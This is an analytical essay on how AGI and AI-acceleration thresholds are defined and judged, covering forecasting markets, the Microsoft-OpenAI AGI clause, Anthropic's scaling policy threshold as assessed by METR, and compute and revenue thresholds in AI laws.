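A forecasting question can also fail because the institution it depends on changes. In September 2021, users could forecast on Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021). Only five people did, with a median date of July 2031. Metaculus closed the question on 14 March 2025 and resolved it as "Ambiguous". The contest had apparently stopped running by then, so no machine could win the medal.

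The question about weakly general AI avoids this problem because it refers only to the type of test that would win the medal. But someone must then decide what the Loebner judges would have accepted. GPT-4.5 fooled most of its interrogators in five-minute games, but that person could reasonably think a prize contest would have been harder.

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, need rules that leave as little as possible to judgement. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a listing on a cryptocurrency wallet's site, uses the simplest kind. Its contracts pay out if OpenAI announces by a given date that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI is the source used to verify the outcome. In a copy from April 2026, prices implied a 15 per cent chance of an announcement before 2027, 26 per cent before 2028 and 44 per cent before 2030.

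The Information, a technology news outlet, had earlier reported that the two biggest prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, gave an 11 to 15 per cent chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year. The contract gives an exact date, but only for the company's announcement, and it doesn't depend on any definition or test of intelligence. OpenAI could build a system that everybody considers an AGI without announcing it, or announce one that nobody else accepts.

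Brockman's claim at Astra's launch that AGI had arrived shows that even this rule can be vague. A holder of the contract could argue that the claim counted as OpenAI's announcement because Brockman is its president and was speaking at its launch. The other side could point out that he called it a personal view and that OpenAI's launch materials made no such claim. The second argument seems stronger, because the rule requires the announcement to come from OpenAI. But the rule doesn't specify who speaks for the company or how firm the statement has to be.

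Another weakness of these contracts is that some potential traders may know the answer or help decide it. The Information reported that companies were rushing to stop employees from betting on prediction markets with confidential information. A market price normally combines what many outsiders think, but here one insider could know more than all of them.

### Do the goalposts move?

Even a clear result doesn't settle the question if people then change the standard. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Deni Ellis Béchard describes a friend saying that AI has already achieved humanlike intelligence. The friend argues that most people in 1995 would agree if they saw today's systems. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has similarly argued that when a machine gains an ability people had thought uniquely human, they decide the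 ability was merely mechanical so they can keep seeing humans as special.

In one of Béchard's examples, chess was a proxy for thinking until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and then it mattered much less. In another, GPT-4.5 passed a controlled version of the Turing test in 2025, and it barely made the news. Someone who had kept the Turing test as the standard could have given 2025 as the date, while people who had since raised the standard were still waiting.

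Many early tests were poor stand-ins for what people cared about. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that by 2018 language models did better than humans on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks. People learned that the benchmark had measured understanding badly; they didn't change their idea of understanding to exclude those models. Chess was a similar case. People who play it very well are often good at other kinds of thinking, so it seemed a sensible sign of intelligence, but Deep Blue could play chess and do nothing else.

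Both accounts are right about some cases. One way to tell which one applies is to look for a failure that the old standard missed. In 2018 anyone could have given a model practical work to do with an unfamiliar document and seen it fail, so dropping the benchmark was a correction. But if somebody rejects a system that can do everything they had asked for, and the only thing they can say it lacks is some newly added achievement, the charge of moving the goalposts is fair.

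The imagined visitors from 1995 are of limited help because they would be judging modern AI on a first impression. They might well call a machine that converses fluently intelligent, but they wouldn't yet have seen it invent a legal case or fail to finish a week's work. In the 1960s, some people credited even the chatbot ELIZA with understanding. The visitors' first impression would show how surprising modern AI would have been in 1995, but not how people then would have judged it after a year of use.

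People can also predict that a standard will prove too weak. Metaculus has a second, stricter question about general AI, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies for play-money trading. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio, and the judges try to expose it as a machine. It must also do well on a wide range of academic questions and programming problems, and be able to assemble a complicated model car. Another Manifold question, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, applies if a system passes. It resolves "yes" if the question's author then finds it absurd to call the system an AGI. Traders gave that a 76 per cent chance.

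Only seven people had traded on it, so the figure means little. The idea is still useful, because critics who write down an objection before a system passes can't have invented it afterwards as an excuse. The author also gave examples of weaknesses that would count, such as being unable in principle to run a company or develop new medicines.

A fixed standard can also stop matching what people mean by AGI. An older copy of Metaculus's four-test question is titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Metaculus later replaced "Artificial General Intelligence" with "weakly general AI". This was more honest than changing the tests, because forecasters can still tell which achievement they are predicting. But if a system passes all four tests next year, the date will mark an event that few people now regard as the arrival of AGI.

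### Forecasts side by side

Forecasts made in 2026 range from 2027 to 2050, and they describe different conditions. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can take over AI research, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can automate all white-collar work. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed.

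| Source | Condition | Forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI can take over AI research | likely in 2027 | November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Metaculus | one system passes the four tests | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | one system passes the stricter tests, including the model car | October 2032 | July 2026 |
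| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 | April–May 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | the same | 2050 | April–May 2026 |

In the Metaculus rows, the stricter tests put the date about four years later, and the need for a robot that can build the car may explain much of that. The forecast for the stricter tests was also steadier than the one for the easier set. In March, Longterm Wiki recorded an estimate of September 2032 for the stricter tests, one month earlier than the July estimate. The gap between definitions can be far larger in surveys of AI researchers. In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for every occupation was 69 years later than the one for every task.

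Forecasters also disagree when the definition is identical. The Manifold copy of the stricter question uses the same criteria as Metaculus but had an expected date of 2036. Only 23 people had traded on it, and an expected date is an average, which a few very late guesses can make later. So the four extra years may come from the method, the crowd or both.

The most informative comparison is between the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute. The AI Futures Project's condition is an AI that dominates top experts at all white-collar work. This is at least as demanding as the institute's condition, an AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in nearly every non-physical occupation. Definitions therefore don't explain the disagreement, because the AI Futures Project has the earlier date. It gives roughly even odds for 2027, about two decades before the date given by the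 institute's experts.

Several smaller differences push the institute's dates later. Its panel has to agree that AGI exists, which could take years after a system first qualifies. Its forecasts also predate a November report in which METR estimated how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. That report helped to move Eli Lifland's forecast for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project. But the institute's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panellist considered 80 per cent likely, and they would be even later without that assumption.

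Even if recognition and the November report each took three years off the experts' forecast, the gap would still be about fifteen years. Most of the difference between the two groups therefore comes from their beliefs about the speed of progress. More generally, Sarma and colleagues find that definitions explain some of the disagreement about AGI, but that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

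The main dispute is about whether AI will sharply speed up its own development. METR's researchers estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Even if the speed rose no further, work that would have taken six years at the old pace would take three years at twice the speed, and anywhere from two to 4.6 years across their range.

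The AI Futures Project expects it to rise further, because better AI would do more of the research. Its forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so a pause could make them wrong even if the project is right about the technology. thezvi largely agrees about the direction but puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at under 50 per cent. He also lists several things people mean by "timelines", including the loss of human control and the death of every person. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" complained that some people say humanity is "no longer in control" when they mean extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence.

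Naam thinks the data from real work at OpenAI and Google count against a rapid take-off. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration at Anthropic. If they are right, progress could slow when spending slows.

Outsiders can't yet judge between these explanations because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish called the material proprietary and said it could have helped competitors. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR and is among those most worried by the report, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Naam wants Anthropic to publish the kind of monthly success rates that OpenAI has, which would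 let both sides check their forecasts against the same work.

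## Thresholds written into contracts, laws and company policies

Companies and governments can't just declare a doubtful threshold "Ambiguous", as Metaculus could with its Loebner Prize question, because someone loses money, rights or freedom when the threshold counts as crossed. Microsoft and OpenAI had an agreement that depended on AGI for nearly seven years before they removed the condition. Anthropic's safety policy and recent AI laws rely on things that are easier to count.

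### The AGI clause

In 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing power but thought that building a product would distract it, so it decided to license its technology instead. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes that July's announcement, in which OpenAI planned to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. The public definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle a legal dispute.

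According to Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. It also stood to gain from that decision, because declaring AGI would have let it keep its best systems for itself. Microsoft, which has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019, would have lost access to them. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI early because of one impressive model.

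A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft added a threshold for AGI based on profits instead of intelligence, The Information reported in December 2024. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. This protected Microsoft, because OpenAI couldn't end the licence until it had such systems.

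Whether a system is "able to generate" a given profit is a forecast. Suppose OpenAI had built a system that it expected to earn $10 billion a year for ten years. It could have claimed AGI on the first day, before Microsoft had received anything from that system. If a rival then released an equally good product and halved OpenAI's expected profits, the same system would no longer have qualified. Profits depend on competition, prices and the number of customers, so a system could also pass the test while being bad at most jobs.

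In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI could no longer decide alone that it had reached AGI, and that an independent expert panel would have to verify its claim. The agreement also reduced the effects of a declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI. If the panel confirmed the claim, Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though that access would end in 2030 anyway. Microsoft also took a 27 per cent stake in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion, so a breakthrough that ended some of its rights would probably still have increased the value of its shares.

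The panel was a better judge than OpenAI, but the announcement didn't explain how the companies would choose its members or what evidence the panel would consider. In February 2026 the companies confirmed that the contract's definition of AGI was unchanged, but they did not publish it. Any panel would have faced the kind of dispute that later broke out over GPT-6 Astra, with a great deal of money depending on the answer.

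The companies dropped the condition two months later. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, both read this as the end of the AGI clause.

Both sides gained something. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue, and no declaration of AGI can end OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud company, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. Foley notes that OpenAI had already begun to arrange such sales with Amazon and Google. Under the original clause, a formal declaration from OpenAI could have ended Microsoft's licence. When Brockman told journalists in September that he thought AGI had arrived, this apparently had no effect on what either company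 owed the other.

### Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for the point at which AI sharply speeds up its own development. Anthropic will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It will also do so if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation.

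For the acceleration test to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress twice as fast as both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a developer normally triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its methods each year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, it would make two years' gains, a factor of 81 (9 × 9), in one year.

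Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why this takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, computing power would still grow by a factor of three, so better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of 27, or three normal years' gains in one. Cotra's own estimate is that methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, a simple model is

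$$\text{speed of progress on methods} \propto \sqrt{L \times E}$$

where *L* is labour and *E* is computing power for experiments. If *E* grows only at its usual rate, improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Later discoveries also take more work than earlier ones, so Cotra suggests that Anthropic's researchers may now need to be about ten times as productive as they would be without AI.

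In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who use its best internal model put their own gain at about 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey, partly because such questions are hard to answer accurately and partly because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. These problems are a good reason to base the threshold on the models' results rather than on researchers' self-reports.

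Anthropic tracks its models' results with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates how many points a year the models gained before and after a chosen release, then divides the later rate by the earlier one. The ratio depends heavily on which release is chosen. In Anthropic's April analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, splitting the data at Opus 4.5 gave a rise from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. Splitting it at the later Opus 4.6 gave a rise from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of about 4.3, but only two months separated Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview.

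METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compared progress before and after October 2025 and found that it had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused this. Outsiders can't reproduce the figure from public models. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, including newer unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7. METR's overall judgement also concerns well-specified tasks, while Anthropic's policy refers to AI capabilities in aggregate, which presumably include open-ended work that models do less well.

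### When did Anthropic cross it?

In August 2026 Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

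The interval that METR later published for the capability index is more than 40 times as wide as the gap between 1.97 and 2. Measurements this uncertain can't show whether a company has crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) therefore calls it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed it, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

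Anthropic's position then changed within two weeks, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The main account of the filings is Zinner's (2026) newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, which lists a bot as co-author. thezvi also quotes the "may imminently meet" wording.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus | it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
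| 2 November | first amendment | it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had missed an acceleration before |
| 5 November | METR | it was plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July |
| 6 November | Cotra, speaking for herself | Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already |
| 9 November | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | this model had not met the threshold, though the judgement was uncertain |
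| 10 November | second amendment | Anthropic had met it, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible because the system card assesses one model, while the amendment concerns where Anthropic expects its research to go. The policy allows for this by using the word "expect". Test scores can establish a faster trend only after the research behind it has happened, so a company that waited for proof would act too late.

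Outsiders can't check the decision, because Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when, and it redacted its forecasts from METR's public report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish promising to publish a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy. The determination appeared in the share-sale documents five days after his promise.

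The policy doesn't require Anthropic to pause when the threshold is met. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, detailed records of its AI development that AI will search for threats, systematic tests of how its models behave, and reports that outsiders review. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic doesn't commit to taking them on its own.

Mediafax's *Anthropic pune frână lansării modelelor avansate de AI* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would start training its next model in January instead of November. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using newly trained AI in research on future models. Amodei described the delay as a precaution, not a response to any particular danger.

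Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the October prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, so Anthropic chose to delay training before it declared the threshold met. The article also objects that only Anthropic knows the original date and that it alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume training. The original AGI clause had the same weakness, since the party with the most to gain or lose was also the judge. External review helps, but METR could publish only what Anthropic allowed.

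### Computing power and revenue in law

Legislators have mostly based thresholds on quantities that a company can count. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it ties to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because these abilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk, and can change the threshold.

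A developer can work out the count before training starts, when there is no model whose abilities could be tested. For example, 10,000 H100 chips running at full speed would pass the European threshold after about 12 days.

California's SB 53, from 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including later fine-tuning, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act also combines computing power with revenue. Revenue is a rough guide to whether a company can afford the paperwork, but a poor measure of what its models can do. A small company with a very dangerous model would avoid the heaviest duties until its revenue grew.

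None of these laws makes a duty depend on AGI. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, defines "artificial superintelligence" as a system that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people across most domains, and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. Because a system only has to match people across most domains, not exceed them, the definition covers systems that most researchers would call AGI rather than superintelligence. The bill's testing duties would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, whether or not the models met that definition.

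### What made some thresholds usable

The thresholds differ in whether people can observe the quantity, who judges the result, what happens when the evidence is unclear, and who can change the rule.

| Threshold | What people measure | Judge | In case of doubt | Who can revise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI clause, 2019 | nothing specific | OpenAI | OpenAI decides | both companies |
| $100 billion test, 2023 | expected profits | OpenAI | OpenAI decides | both companies |
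| Expert panel, 2025 | undisclosed | the panel, after OpenAI declares AGI | Microsoft keeps its rights, some only until 2030 | both companies |
| Payments, April 2026 | the date and the total paid | nobody needs to judge | no doubt is likely | both companies |
| Anthropic's policy | growth in capabilities, and its cause | Anthropic, with outside review | a plausible link to automation is enough | Anthropic |
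| EU AI Act | calculations used in training | European Commission | the duties apply unless the developer shows that its model is an exception | the Commission, for the number |
| SB 53 | calculations and revenue | California's attorney general and the courts | no special rule | the state legislature |

The treatment of doubt matters most when the evidence is noisy. A rule for doubt amounts to choosing how probable something must be before people act on it. If missing a real event costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*, acting makes sense once the probability exceeds

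$$p^* = \frac{F}{F + M}$$

If missing a dangerous acceleration would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, a company should act once the probability of such an acceleration reaches 10 per cent. Anthropic's word "plausible" suits that situation. A finding of AGI would have stripped Microsoft of its rights, so a mistaken finding could have been at least as bad as failing to recognise AGI. Such a finding should therefore require a probability of at least 50 per cent, and it was sensible for the 2025 agreement to make OpenAI convince a panel.

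Crude measures are also more acceptable when mistakes do little harm. If the European presumption covers a harmless model, its developer has to notify the Commission and argue for an exception. But if OpenAI had wrongly declared AGI under the original clause, Microsoft could have lost the technology behind many of its products.

The main objection to measurable stand-ins is that they gradually stop matching what they stand for. Goodhart's law explains part of this, since a developer could stop training just below 10²⁶ calculations and use more computing power when the model is running. Better methods can also weaken the match without anyone intending it. If they keep cutting the computation needed to a third each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today would need about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. It would then fall below the European threshold despite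 being just as capable.

Revising the number regularly is the obvious solution, but it requires deciding who may do so. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. In February 2026 it gave up its commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic argued that if careful companies paused alone, careless ones would set the pace. That is a serious argument, but the company still released itself from its own commitment. The Commission must follow a formal legal procedure to change the European number, which is slower but harder to manipulate.

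Revising the threshold also requires agreement about what it represents. If 10²⁵ calculations represents a fixed level of ability, the threshold should fall by a factor of three each year as methods improve, to about 4 × 10²² after five years. If it represents the most advanced models, it should rise as developers spend more. With computing power growing threefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, it would reach about 2.4 × 10²⁷ over the same period. The Act's reference to the most advanced models supports raising the threshold, but concern about a particular dangerous ability is a reason to lower it.
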